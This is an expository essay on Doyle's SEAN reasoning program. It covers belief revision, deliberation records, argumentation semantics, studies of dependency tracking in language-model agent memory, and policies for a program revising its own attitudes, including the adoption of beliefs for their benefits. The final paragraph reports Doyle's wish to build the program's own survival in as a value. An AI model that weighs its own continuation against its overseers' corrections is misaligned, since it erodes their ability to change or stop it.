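De Kleer had used Doyle's TMS and similar systems to analyze electronic circuits and found them inadequate. To locate a fault, a program has to compare several hypotheses about which component has failed, but the TMS holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Once the program has given up A in the example about Ann, it can no longer work out what follows from A, even though the contradiction undermines only conclusions that need both A and B. The program also has no direct way to return to an earlier set of assumptions.

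De Kleer's assumption-based TMS (ATMS) gives each node a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which the node follows. Suppose either of Ann's engagements would make her miss lunch. The label for "Ann misses lunch" is then {A}, {B}. The contradiction follows from {A, B}, so the ATMS records this set as a *nogood* and removes every set that contains it from all labels. The label for "Ann misses lunch" stays the same. The program can tell whether a statement holds under certain assumptions by checking whether they include one of the sets in the statement's label, so it can compare hypotheses without switching between them.

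With *n* assumptions, however, there are up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets to consider. De Kleer recommends the ATMS for problems that call for many or all solutions, and the older kind of TMS when only one is needed. The ATMS as a whole would probably suit SEAN poorly, because each of SEAN's inferences adds another assumption (that the inference is undefeated), so *n* would grow with every step of reasoning. SEAN also needs a single current state of mind to act on. But labels could help it compare what would follow from each option within one decision.

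### Revising beliefs without recorded reasons

Another tradition does without recorded reasons. In the *coherence* approach, a belief is acceptable if it fits with the rest, regardless of how the believer arrived at it. The standard version is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a state of belief as a set of sentences *K*, usually together with all their logical consequences, and has three operations:

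- Expansion, *K* + α, adds the sentence α and whatever follows from it.
- Contraction, *K* − α, removes α while giving up as little else as possible.
- Revision adds α and keeps the result consistent. It can be defined as (*K* − ¬α) + α, which means first removing the belief that α is false and then adding α.

Contraction usually has several possible results. To stop believing "α and β", for example, one can give up either part. AGM theorists therefore rank sentences by *epistemic entrenchment*, so that the less entrenched ones are given up first.

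This ranking can serve some of the purposes of recorded reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. They then stop believing that it is raining. Two of their other beliefs are "if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining" and "if it is not raining, Oscar is wearing his hat". Together these imply that it is raining, so they must give one up. If the first is more entrenched, they also give up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the second is more entrenched, they keep it. In the RMS, the belief about the hat goes out along with the belief about the rain, unless the hat belief has another valid justification.

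Gärdenfors argued that recorded reasons are therefore unnecessary. He also thought that keeping track of them takes more effort than it is worth, because beliefs rarely lose their justification. Gilbert Harman added that people seldom remember their reasons and often keep a belief after the original evidence for it has been discredited.

Doyle replied in 1992 that the two approaches differ much less than this suggests. The RMS was also designed to change as few beliefs as possible, although it only approximates this. It can even imitate Harman's believers, who keep a belief until they have a reason to give it up. To do this, the program gives each belief α a justification with an empty inlist and "α has been directly challenged" in the outlist. As for what people remember, Doyle points out that a useful program doesn't have to reason as people do.

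Doyle observes that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches require. If all outlists are empty, the time needed to update the RMS grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. With nonempty outlists it can grow exponentially, but so can the time needed for AGM revision, even if the entrenchment ranking never changes. If the ranking is supposed to capture everything that reasons do, it has to change whenever they do, and updating it should take roughly as much computation as updating the reasons. This answers Gärdenfors, but the cubic bound doesn't apply to SEAN, because every justification in SEAN includes an outlist entry for its possible defeat. SEAN's update time would depend on how often those entries formed loops, which nobody had measured.

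Doyle also doubts that a ranking can fully replace reasons. If α and β are independent and equally entrenched, each is intuitively a reason for "α or β". But removing either one leaves "α or β" in place, so neither is a reason for it under the definition that Gärdenfors discusses. The RMS stores two justifications for "α or β", as it does for node 4.

Doyle left open whether the two approaches are mathematically equivalent, and *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proved that they are. They still differ in how a program stores a new inference. With reasons, it adds one record, whereas with a ranking it may have to reorder many sentences. SEAN's method of arguing also requires a record of the individual step under dispute, so that the program can defeat that step and keep the others.

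### Reasons in the memory of language-model agents

Agents based on language models now face the problem that Doyle's TMS was meant to solve. They often store memories as separate facts, and a new fact replaces an old one only if the system detects a conflict between them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to memories when a fact they depend on no longer holds, in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*.

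In their simulated conversations, an agent checks things such as software libraries and datasets before publishing them, and remembers the verdicts to avoid repeating the checks. In one conversation, a library passes in session 1, partly because a signing key further up the chain is valid. In session 23, the user mentions a notice revoking the key. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory correctly records that the library passed, but the key appears in neither the request nor the record.

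The Tether system gives each verdict a list of the items it derives from, in effect an inlist. Before the agent reads a verdict, ordinary code follows these lists through the whole memory. If any item the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can check it again.

The main test covered 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an item, across 60 simulated worlds. The agent published 62% of the items that should have failed because of an upstream problem when it used a memory of separate facts, and 0.3% when it used Tether. Tether needed 2.54 checks per request, compared with 1.08 for the memory of separate facts and 4.05 for checking everything. Discarding all old verdicts after any failure was as safe as Tether for items with upstream problems but took 32% more checks.

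These results depend on complete records. SEAN generates its own justifications as it makes inferences, whereas Tether's language model has to extract them from conversation. The agent published 9.4% of the items with upstream failures when the user described the dependency in a session before the one with the verdict, and 22.1% when the description came later. In these tests, it published 1 of the 370 failing items whose chain of dependencies was fully recorded, but 40 of the 81 with a missing link. Weaker language models also missed more links and more failures.

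Tether keeps only one list of dependencies per verdict, so it cannot represent a belief with two independent reasons. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a system that can. For each possible link between two beliefs, a language model judges whether the second would still hold if the first failed. StateGraph then marks a belief as no longer valid only if something it strictly depended on has failed and no independent support remains. The researchers compared StateGraph with their own reimplementation of an earlier system, CUPMem, on 50 test cases they wrote. StateGraph scored higher on F1, a standard accuracy measure, for identifying which other beliefs and plans to revise. Its lead was 6.9 percentage points when these were one step from the change and 26.0 points at three or more steps.

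Tracking dependencies better does not always lead to better answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, gave a similar system the correct dependencies and asked it 300 questions. It made 3 errors with the step that passes changes on to dependent memories and 11 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. One likely explanation is that each case had only six old memories and one new fact, so the model could often detect the relevant change without that step. In the Tether experiment, the agent often could not see the upstream failure. When it saw no record of that failure and relied on an outdated verdict from the memory of separate facts, it published 645 of 657 failing items. Yiqi Wang of the University of Southern Queensland is the first author of all three studies, and each tested its system on a benchmark that its own researchers had built.

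## How does the program deliberate, and when does it stop?

SEAN can tell from its recorded reasons that Ann's meeting and her seminar conflict, but not which of the two assumptions to drop. It decides this by deliberating, as it does when choosing what to do next or which method to use. Its policies supply the options and the arguments.

### Policies as values

An ordinary intention, such as "I intend to visit George", is finished once the program has acted on it. "I intend to visit George whenever I am in New York" has a condition, so no single act completes it. Doyle, following McDermott's usage, calls an intention with a condition a policy, and interprets it as an intention to *reason* in a certain way. When the program is in New York and deciding what to do, the policy makes it add visiting George to its options, with a reason for choosing that option, but does not make it go.

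This allows exceptions. If George has the flu, the program can override the reason for visiting him today, and the policy will still supply the same reason on the next trip. Doyle compares policies to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie obligations, which bind a person unless something more pressing overrides them.

Policies also serve as the program's values. In this design, preferring one action to another means intending to use reasons for the first to defeat reasons for the second. Doyle uses such policies to order intentions, to make one desire stronger than another, and to make the program hold some beliefs more firmly than others. In Ann's case, a policy of trusting entries in the official calendar might determine which assumption the program drops.

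A value therefore influences a decision only if the program finds the policy at the right moment, which again raises Bar-Hillel's unanswered question about relevance. A program with excellent policies but a poor search procedure would behave as if it lacked some of its values.

### The deliberation record

Many decisions need no deliberation. Someone buying a can of tuna can take the same brand as last time unless the price has changed. Doyle calls this choosing, and treats it as following a procedure in which earlier decisions have fixed the policies to use. For less routine decisions, the program creates a record with six parts. The examples come from Doyle's detailed case of a robot that sees someone approaching a door.

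| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intention to make this decision | Decide what to do about the person approaching |
| Options | The alternatives found so far | Hold the door |
| Considerations | Intentions to apply policies that look relevant | Apply the policy on chivalry |
| Reasons | Arguments about the options and about other reasons | Chivalry favors holding the door |
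| Reflections | Records of decisions about how to proceed | Continue, since nothing has been considered yet |
| Outcome | The option chosen | Hold the door |

Considerations are separate from reasons because a policy can be relevant without producing a reason in the case at hand. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Search the current intentions for policies that look relevant, and form an intention to apply each one.
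2. Reflect on whether to continue.
3. If so, take one policy and test its condition. The answer is "holds", "doesn't hold" or "can't tell". If the condition holds, carry out the policy's instructions.
4. If this produces a new reason, search for policies about reasons of that sort and apply them immediately. Do the same for any reasons that these policies produce, until no more turn up.
5. Return to step 2.

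The program records the answer to each test and the grounds for it, so it can return to a "can't tell" when it has more information. Until then, it treats "can't tell" like "doesn't hold" and does not apply the policy. This can be dangerous if, for example, a policy provides a reason against lowering a load when someone is standing underneath. If the program can't tell whether anyone is there, it records no objection. The designer would have to reverse the condition, so that the objection applies unless the program has established that the space is empty. For important policies, the program can also replace the quick standard test with an explicit intention to find out whether the condition holds, and use its full reasoning abilities to do so.

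The instructions in a policy come from a small vocabulary. Four of them do most of the work:

- PRO adds a reason for an option or for another reason.
- CON adds a reason against an option or against another reason.
- PREFER puts one option above others, by using any good reason for the preferred option against the reasons for the others.
- DEFAULT supports an option for as long as no other option has a good reason.

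The program stores every reason as a defeasible justification in the RMS, so a later reason can always override it. PREFER and DEFAULT create policies, which then produce reasons as the deliberation goes on.

### Robbie at the door

Doyle's robot, Robbie, is about to open a door and walk through it when its visual system detects a woman approaching. Robbie interrupts its plan to decide what to do about her, and three policies turn out to be relevant:

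- *Chivalry.* If a woman is approaching while Robbie is opening a door, add the option of holding it for her and a reason for doing so.
- *Objection to chivalry.* If a reason comes from the chivalry policy, add a reason against that reason. Robbie has learned that many women find chivalry insulting.
- *Politeness.* If any non-threatening person is approaching while Robbie is opening a door, add a reason for holding it.

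Robbie applies them in this order:

| After applying | Chivalrous reason | Objection | Polite reason | Is there a valid reason to hold the door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivalry | valid | | | yes |
| Objection to chivalry | invalid | valid | | no |
| Politeness | invalid | valid | valid | yes |

Robbie finds no further policies and holds the door, out of politeness.

The objection is to the chivalrous reason for holding the door, not to holding it. If it had been a reason against holding doors for women, it would also have counted against the polite reason, and Robbie would have needed another policy to resolve that conflict. McDermott's NASL, the program that SEAN's interpreter extends, decided by discarding, keeping or combining options until one was left. Because NASL recorded no reasons, it had no way to represent an objection to a reason.

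There can also be reasons against an objection. Doyle imagines Robbie travelling back to the early twentieth century, where the objection to chivalry no longer applies. This gives Robbie a reason against the objection, which makes the objection invalid and the chivalrous reason valid again.

Robbie next has to decide how to hold the door. By default, it would hold the door just long enough for the next person to take it. But it recognizes the woman as a friend it has not seen for some time, which is a good reason to hold the door until she has passed and greet her. Because there is now a good reason for another option, the default loses its support.

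### Deciding whether to decide

At step 2, the program deliberates separately about the progress of the original deliberation, which Doyle calls second-order deliberation. The program can apply another policy, work on another unfinished part of the decision, or make, delay, or abandon the decision. It can also replace the question. For example, someone choosing an outline for a paper may realize that they first need to know who will read it.

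The program considers the first five possibilities in the order just given and takes the first one that has a good reason for it and none against. It therefore decides only when it has run out of policies to apply, unless it has a reason to stop sooner, such as a shortage of time.

To see whether it is in a position to decide, the program sorts its options into four classes:

| Class | Valid reason for it? | Valid reason against it? |
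|---|---|---|
| PNC ("pro, no con") | yes | no |
| PC ("pro and con") | yes | yes |
| CNP ("con, no pro") | no | yes |
| NPNC ("no pro, no con") | no | no |

The program could simply take an option once it is the only one in PNC. Under this rule, Robbie could have acted on chivalry after applying a single policy. Doyle wanted to prevent such haste and took a lesson from Alfred P. Sloan, the longtime head of General Motors. Even when his executives all agreed on a plan, Sloan would not let them adopt it until they had argued about it, because every plan has flaws and unanimity might mean that everyone had missed them.

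In Doyle's version, the program may choose a PNC option only if the option has been *defended*, meaning that there was once a valid reason against it. If several PNC options have been defended, the program picks one at random. If none has, it does not decide. If every option is in CNP and has lost a valid reason in its favor, the program rejects the decision.

Robbie breaks this rule. It moves the option of holding the door from PNC to NPNC and back to PNC, because the only objection is to the chivalrous reason. There is never a valid reason against holding the door, so the option is never defended. The rules for deciding under pressure would not help, since they apply only when PNC is empty. If Robbie had followed all the rules, it could only have delayed or abandoned the decision, leaving the woman to open the door herself.

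The rule can also miss a real defense. Doyle suggests recording the four classes each time the program reflects on whether to continue, but in step 4 the program responds to each new reason before it reflects again. If it raises an objection to an option and immediately answers it, the next record shows the option in PNC, with no sign of the objection. But a trivial objection with an easy answer is enough to make an option defended if the timing is right. Doyle considered the rule too weak, and wanted it to consider how thoroughly the program had searched for relevant policies in the time it had. That would be a better test than whether there had been an argument, and it would let Robbie choose an option that nobody had any reason to oppose.

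Some decisions are dilemmas, in which every option with a reason for it also has a reason against it and no policy decides between them. If the program is under pressure to decide and has considered everything it can find, it picks at random from the options that have reasons both for and against them. If there are none, it picks at random from the options that have no reasons either way. If every option has only reasons against it, the program picks one at random or rejects the decision.

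Doing this is less neutral than it looks. Suppose Robbie is in a hurry and can either push past the woman or wait. Pushing would save a second but might hurt her, so it is in PC. Robbie has no reasons for or against waiting, so it is in NPNC. Following the rule, Robbie pushes. A better-equipped program would have a policy that the risk of injury defeats saving a second as a reason, which would move pushing to CNP. But the rules for dilemmas are meant for cases where such policies are missing.

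### Preferences that run in a circle

Three sensible policies can produce preferences that no decision can satisfy. Suppose Doyle's farmer has three ways of dividing the land, A, B and C, and judges them by three values:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A | B | C |
| Safety from enemies | B | C | A |
| Old promises | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three values rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. A program that follows the majority of its values would therefore have circular preferences.

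A different way of combining the values might avoid this circle, but it would still fail at least one of the conditions in a theorem that Doyle cites. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied how to combine different people's rankings. He proved that if there are at least three options, no method can meet all of these conditions for every set of rankings: it produces a consistent overall ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, it compares any two options using only how each person ranks those two, and it does not always follow one person's ranking. The theorem also applies to one person's rankings by different values.

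Now suppose there is a good reason for each option: *a* for A, *b* for B and *c* for C. Preferring A to B means that *b* is valid only if *a* is not. Likewise, the other preferences make *c* valid only if *b* is not, and *a* valid only if *c* is not. If *a* is valid, *b* is invalid, so *c* is valid, so *a* is invalid. If *a* is invalid, *b* is valid, so *c* is invalid, so *a* is valid. Neither assignment works, so the RMS has a loop without a solution.

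With only two options, each preferred to the other, there are two solutions, and Doyle expected the RMS to keep whichever reason came first. Circles of odd length cause a problem, and the RMS would respond by forming an intention to defeat one of the preferences. The designer would have to supply policies for choosing which one. If all three preferences come from values the farmer takes equally seriously, there may be no good reason to give up any one of them.

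### Which arguments survive

Fifteen years after the thesis, Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a general account of when an argument withstands its opponents. It ignores what the arguments are about. A framework is just a set of arguments together with a relation showing which attacks which. A set *S* of arguments defends an argument if *S* attacks everything that attacks that argument. From this, Dung defines several ways in which a set can be acceptable:

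- *S* is *admissible* if none of its members attacks another and it defends them all.
- *S* is *preferred* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- *S* is *stable* if none of its members attacks another and it attacks every argument outside it.
- The *grounded* set is the most cautious choice. In a finite framework, one finds it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding those that the set defends, and repeating until nothing changes.

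In the case of Robbie in the early twentieth century, the historical reason attacks the objection, and the objection attacks the chivalrous reason. Nothing attacks the historical reason or the polite one, so they enter the grounded set first. They defend the chivalrous reason, which enters next. The objection stays out. The grounded set is also the only preferred set and the only stable one, so all the definitions give the same result.

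Dung proved that the definitions always agree when there is no infinite chain of arguments in which each attacks the one before. In a finite framework, this means that the attacks never run in a circle. When they do, the definitions can differ. If two arguments attack each other, the grounded set leaves both out, but there are two preferred sets with one argument in each. If three arguments attack one another in a circle, no single argument can defend itself, so the only preferred set is empty and there is no stable set.

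When the reasons form a simple network of objections, the RMS in effect looks for a stable set, because it must count every reason as either valid or invalid, so it fails on a circle of three preferences. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) notes that a finite framework without circles of odd length always has a stable set. A framework with an odd circle may still have one, because an argument from outside can attack a member of the circle and break it. Doyle's remedy does this by defeating one preference.

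Dung questioned whether a missing stable set is a fault that needs a remedy. In one of his examples, five people are looking for partners. Two of them love each other. Among the other three, the first loves the second, the second loves the third, and the third loves the first. No arrangement for these three is stable, because someone can always get a partner they prefer. The couple can still marry, and the only preferred set contains just that marriage. Dung argued that the framework describes this situation correctly and that the difficulty lies in the situation itself.

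The same could be true of the farmer. If each value is sound, a program that gives up one preference to restore order distorts what it cares about. It could instead leave the three reasons unsettled, keep its other conclusions, and treat the decision as a dilemma. This would improve on the RMS, where one odd circle leaves the program's beliefs as a whole with no legal state, but it would not tell the farmer how to divide the land. *Abstractly Interpreting Argumentation Frameworks for Sharpening Extensions* (2018) discusses a later proposal by Baroni and colleagues, under which the program accepts the largest conflict-free parts of a circle. In a circle of three, each of these parts is a single argument, so the program would still have to pick one of the three without a reason.

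A program may need to check in advance whether this can happen to it. Checking for odd circles is fairly quick, but they do not always cause trouble. Deciding whether every preferred set is stable is much harder. Zhang and Liu (2026) note in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* that this problem is complete for the class Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, so no efficient method exists unless some widely held assumptions about computation are false. They look for conditions on the paths of attacks that guarantee every preferred set is stable.

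Dung's basic framework also doesn't include preferences, and later researchers added them in several ways. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) describes one version in which preferences between arguments are themselves conclusions of arguments and can be defeated, as was already true of SEAN's preferences in 1980.

### Does deliberation always end?

Dung's theory evaluates a given set of arguments, whereas SEAN has to find them one by one. In step 4, SEAN looks for reasons about reasons without reconsidering whether to continue, so this search has to end by itself unless an unrelated intention interrupts it.

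Doyle argues that the search for reasons will end if the policies are properly organized. Each policy about reasons has a condition that describes a chain of some length, such as a reason for an option, or a reason against a reason for an option. Each round of the search calls for policies that describe chains one link longer than in the round before. If the program has finitely many policies, their chains have a maximum length, and the search ends when it reaches that length.

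Even if this is right, deliberation may take a long time to stop. Suppose the program has sixty policies, ten for each length from one to six, and each applies to every chain of its length. The program would find ten reasons about a single option, a hundred reasons about those reasons, and so on up to a million at the sixth level, for a total of 1,111,110.

Doyle concedes in a footnote that the "proof" has holes, but he expects no serious difficulties and puts off the matter until there is a working program to study. Several of the holes are already visible in the design.

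The argument assumes that each policy applies to chains of one particular length. But a designer might naturally give a program the policy of objecting to any reason it has not yet questioned. Each objection is itself a new reason, so the policy applies again, and a single policy produces an endless chain. Robbie's objection to chivalry might do the same. Doyle describes a policy of this kind as applying to any reason that is a "repercussion" of policies about chivalry. The objection depends on the record of the chivalrous reason, so it could count as a repercussion too. Robbie would then object to its own objection, and so on. The designer can avoid this by restricting the policy to reasons that come directly from the chivalry policy.

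The number of policies may also grow during the search, because policies can create policies. PREFER and DEFAULT are fairly safe by themselves, since the policies they create only add objections. A policy that creates others like itself is dangerous. Suppose a policy raises an objection and creates a second policy to check it. The second policy objects to that objection and creates a third, and so on. Each policy describes a chain of fixed length, as the argument requires, and the program has only finitely many policies at any moment, but it never runs out of them because each one creates another.

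Another gap in the argument is that it covers only reasons about existing options, but policies can add new ones. For example, someone negotiating the price of a house might have a policy of considering the price halfway between any two offers. A program with this policy that starts with $200,000 and $220,000 would add $210,000, then $205,000 and $215,000, and so on. In this case the program does return to step 2 and could stop. But it normally applies another policy if it can, rather than deciding, so it will go on unless some policy supplies a reason against continuing.

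The program at least cannot reflect on its own reflection forever, because when it deliberates about whether to continue, it doesn't reflect on the progress of that deliberation. It makes the final choice using the fixed order of preference. Doyle would have liked a single procedure that could reflect at every level, but saw that it would need special rules for stopping.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of steps, after which the program decides from the reasons it has so far. The limit guarantees that deliberation ends, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision, because one more argument can reverse the result. Without a policy on politeness, for example, Robbie would hold the door if it stopped after considering one policy, but would have no reason to hold it after considering two. Where to set the limit depends on the value of further thinking.

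### Reasons or numbers

Doyle rejects scoring as a general way to choose between options, calling it the "chauvinism of values", even though a program that picked the option with the highest score could avoid most of this machinery. Someone designing a car has to consider its cost, reliability, elegance, environmental harm, legality and ease of repair, among other things. Combining these into one score requires fixed rates of exchange between them, often without any good basis, and the score does not show what the rates were. Scoring also gives an answer even when the designer's values do not support one. Doyle would still let a program choose a single scale for itself.

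A decision theorist would reply that a common unit for cost and elegance can be derived from a person's preferences, so nobody has to start with one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between uncertain prospects meet a few conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average. These numbers, called utilities, summarize the preferences. Because they apply to whole outcomes, they can take context into account, unlike MYCIN's fixed strengths.

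The theorem doesn't answer the complaint about values that cannot be compared, because it assumes completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Doyle denies that this is always true.

A separate argument for completeness is that a program without it can make trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose a program cannot rank a house near work against a house near family, even if the house near work has a garage. It starts with the house near work that has a garage, and someone offers to exchange it for the house near family. The program cannot rank the two, so it picks at random and may accept. Someone then offers to exchange the house near family for a house near work without a garage, and again it picks at random. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with a house it considers worse than the one it started with.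 With equal chances of accepting or refusing each offer, this happens one time in four.

SEAN keeps records of its deliberations, so it could avoid this if someone wrote a policy that provides a reason against any option worse than one the program gave up earlier in the same series of exchanges. Incomparable values therefore do not have to lead to such losses.

Doing without numbers causes another problem, which is harder to avoid. In SEAN, a reason is either valid or invalid. An option with three excellent reasons for it and one slight drawback is in the same class, PC, as an option with one slight advantage and three grave drawbacks. To tell them apart, the program needs policies about which reasons override which, and those policies must also take amounts into account. Politeness may override haste when holding the door takes five seconds, but not when a crowd is coming and it would take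 ten minutes. The policies must take probabilities into account too, since a one percent risk of injury and a fifty percent risk call for different decisions. A designer who writes exceptions for all these cases is rebuilding a numerical scale piece by piece, with less assurance that the pieces are consistent.

The two methods can be combined. In one of Doyle's examples, a policy calculates the price per ounce of each can of tuna and adds a reason for buying the cheapest. Similarly, a policy could calculate an expected utility wherever the program has a scale it treats as reliable, and add the result as one reason among others. The program could then override that reason if, for example, it learned that the calculation left something out.

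## What prompts the program to change its own attitudes, and how does it make the change?

SEAN can deliberate about itself in the same way it deliberates about objects in its surroundings. Some of the policies it applies when deciding what to do next concern its own attitudes. Chapter 6 of Doyle's thesis gives these policies a common form: if the current set of attitudes has property P, there is a reason to make change C. Doyle assumes that deliberation usually won't change whether the attitudes have P.

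The program can override this reason, as it can any policy. If it decides to change an attitude, it deliberates again about how to do so and forms an intention or a plan. It can therefore explain the change later, whereas an ordinary program that overwrites a variable keeps no record of why it did so.

### What the policies look for

The table gives one case for each main kind of trigger. The crane and the singing are Doyle's examples.

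| Property of the attitudes | Example | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction has failed. | The program raises a crane, but the load stays on the ground. | Explain the failure. |
| Two beliefs conflict. | Ann is at a meeting and at a seminar at the same time. | Remove the conflict. |
| Assumptions support a harmful outlook. | From its poor singing, the program infers that it is a terrible person. | Draw another conclusion, such as that it should take lessons. |
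| A desire leads only to frustration. | The program wants to beat a chess program that is far too strong for it. | Try to give up the desire. |
| An intention has lost its purpose. | The program is about to climb a ladder to change a light bulb when someone else changes it. | Abandon the intention. |
| Values conflict, or the result depends on the order of the options. | The farmer's values favor three divisions of the land in a circle. | Modify the values. |

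The policy on harmful outlooks applies only if the program's existing inferences would also support a better outlook under another interpretation. Some sets of justifications have two legal states, as with "to be" and "not to be". If one state is gloomier, the program can switch to the other without going against any of its reasons. In the singing example, however, the inference itself is bad, so the program should reject it even if it does no harm.

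A frustrating desire may still be worth keeping. If wanting to beat a chess opponent makes the program practice, the policy of removing frustrating desires doesn't apply. Doyle might give up a taste for soft drinks, but not the habit of buying too many books, because it nearly always does some good. Other policies add desires, for example by copying those of someone the program admires.

Intentions that clean up after earlier steps are also an exception. Once someone else has changed the bulb, the program should not climb the ladder but should still put it away.

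The farmer prefers division A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the order of comparison can determine the decision. If the farmer compares two divisions and then compares the preferred one with the third, the farmer always chooses the third. Starting with C and B, the farmer keeps B and then replaces it with A. Starting with B and A, the farmer keeps A and then replaces it with C.

Two further policies on values save effort. If long deliberations keep reaching the same result, the program can store that result as a new policy. Doyle, for example, decided long ago always to hold doors for people and no longer deliberates about it. If the program keeps meeting a dilemma that it can only settle at random, it can adopt a new value that resolves the dilemma.

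### How a belief changes

In the crane example, the program predicts that the load will rise because it has raised the crane and assumes that the cable will hold. Its sensors report that the load has not moved. It could resolve the conflict as follows:

1. It traces the reasons for the two conflicting beliefs and finds three things it could doubt: that it really raised the crane, that the cable held, and that its sensors are right.
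2. It lists the possible revisions. Either it imagined raising the crane, or the cable snapped, or the sensors are wrong.
3. It applies policies that favor one revision over another. For example, a policy of trusting two sensors when they agree would count against blaming the sensors.
4. It defeats the justification for the belief that loses. If that is the belief about the cable, the program may also add a justification for the opposite belief, that the cable snapped.

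Any of the three revisions would restore consistency, so the program uses its policies to choose among them. One revision may require others. If the cable snapped, the program has to decide what to believe about the crane's condition and the other jobs it planned to use the crane for. Doyle therefore has the program alternate between deciding and revising until its beliefs are consistent again.

The right revision also depends on whether the program has acted or is only planning. If it finds a conflict while planning, it can drop the imagined action and try another. If it has already acted, dropping the belief that it did so means concluding that it hallucinated the action.

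Policies can include very specific advice about such choices. In one of Doyle's examples, a person who feels cold after taking a certain drug should blame the drug, not the weather. This advice lets the person explain why they feel cold even though a thermometer shows that it is hot and everyone nearby is sweating.

Doyle wanted primitives to make routine revisions themselves. When the program moves a block, for example, it should just drop its belief about the block's old location. STRIPS did something similar with lists of statements to add and delete after each action. Scott Fahlman's 1974 program BUILD, which planned block constructions, had procedures for choosing between revisions, but they always rejected a planned action and never a belief about the blocks.

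SEAN can reject an action, a belief or an inference. Doyle describes a would-be mathematician who believes that irrational numbers far outnumber rational ones. This person also knows that there is a rational number between any two irrationals and an irrational between any two rationals, and infers that neither kind can outnumber the other, which contradicts the first belief. Both starting beliefs are part of mathematics, so the person has to reject the inference.

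### Adopting a belief for its benefits

Under the most questionable policy in the catalogue, the program replaces beliefs that might have bad effects in the future. Doyle's modern example is a business executive who becomes a Republican because the superiors who decide promotions are Republicans. The classic example is Pascal's wager. In Doyle's version, Pascal reasoned that someone with faith in God would at worst miss some of life's pleasures and at best gain heaven, while someone without it would at best enjoy those pleasures and at worst suffer forever in hell, so he adopted the faith.

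Doyle calls this a leap of faith. Let W stand for the beliefs that make up the wager, G for "God exists", and R for the program's record that it adopted G. The program makes the leap in three steps:

1. It forms an intention to adopt G. This intention depends on W.
2. It carries out the intention and records having done so, which brings R in.
3. It gives G the justification (SL (R)). Neither W nor the intention is on the inlist.

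The wager thus causes the belief but is not one of its recorded reasons. If the program later finds a flaw in the wager, W goes out, but R stays in because the program did adopt the belief, and R keeps G in. The program can also adopt policies that defend G whenever it conflicts with something else. Doyle suggests that people find it hard to maintain a new position partly because they adopt the belief without the policies that would give it any effect.

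Leaving W out of the justification makes some sense, because the wager is about the benefits of believing in God and is not evidence that God exists. But R, the record of adopting the belief, is not evidence either. The program could have adopted "God does not exist" in the same way, with a record of the same form. SEAN was supposed to hold beliefs only for reasons. G formally has a reason, but if a record of adoption counts as one, the program can give itself a reason to believe anything.

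The belief can also persist after it stops being useful, as when the executive moves to a company run by Democrats and no longer has a motive for being a Republican.

Policies that defend existing beliefs make this worse. Suppose worrying about its crane's cable slowed the program down, so it adopted the belief that the cable is sound. If the crane then fails to lift a load, these policies will push the program toward attributing the failure to its sensors or memory, and it might keep using a damaged crane.

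Defenders of such arguments distinguish two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* separates having reason to think that a proposition is true from having reason to induce belief in it. Someone can have the second without the first, so taking steps to acquire a belief may be rational even when the evidence for it is weak. The main objection the entry considers is that evidence alone should regulate belief. SEAN's records fit the distinction fairly well, since the reason to induce the belief supports the intention and not the belief. The problem is that once G is among the program's beliefs, the program reasons from it as it would from a belief based on evidence.

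A more limited defense is available where the evidence leaves room for choice. Jackson (2021), in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, argues that defenders of the wager can answer two prominent objections if the evidence rationally permits more than one attitude to the existence of God. SEAN's policy on harmful outlooks already has a limit of this kind, because it lets the program switch only to an outlook that its existing inferences support. The leap-of-faith policy has no such limit, and adding one would rule out the belief about the cable once the evidence clearly showed that the cable had snapped.

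Pascal may not have had anything like SEAN's method in mind. *Religious Conversion, Self Deception, and Pascals Wager* argues that the conversion he describes is more like joining the Flat Earth Society than like hypnosis, and concludes that he was not asking unbelievers to deceive themselves. People who join such a society presumably come to believe through the arguments and company they find there. SEAN's leap is closer to hypnosis, because the program installs the belief directly.

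Unlike someone under hypnosis, however, SEAN can remember what it did. It could search for beliefs that rest only on a record of adoption, trace each record to the intention behind it, and check whether the motive still holds. A policy of doing this regularly would deal with the executive's outdated belief. In many cases the program could avoid adopting the belief at all, and instead adopt a policy of acting as if it were true. That would probably be enough to get the executive promoted, but it would not get Pascal into heaven if that requires sincere faith.

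### Revising values, and the value of survival

Doyle warns that most of the chapter is "exceedingly vague" and encourages casual readers to skip it. He had tested only some of its techniques. If the program sometimes acts as though it believed something and sometimes as though it believed the opposite, one policy requires it to resolve the conflict, but Doyle had no suggestions for how to do this.

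The largest gap is in how to revise values. Doyle had not worked on this and knew of no one who had. The program could reject a policy as it rejects a belief, by defeating its justification, but it is less clear how it should choose which policy to reject. The program uses its values to choose between conflicting beliefs, but when the values themselves conflict, it can appeal only to other values, and it may have none left, as happened to the farmer.

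Doyle wanted the program to have its own survival built in as a value from the start. This gives it a reason not to make fatal changes, such as abandoning all its procedures without replacing them, which would leave it with no way to act.

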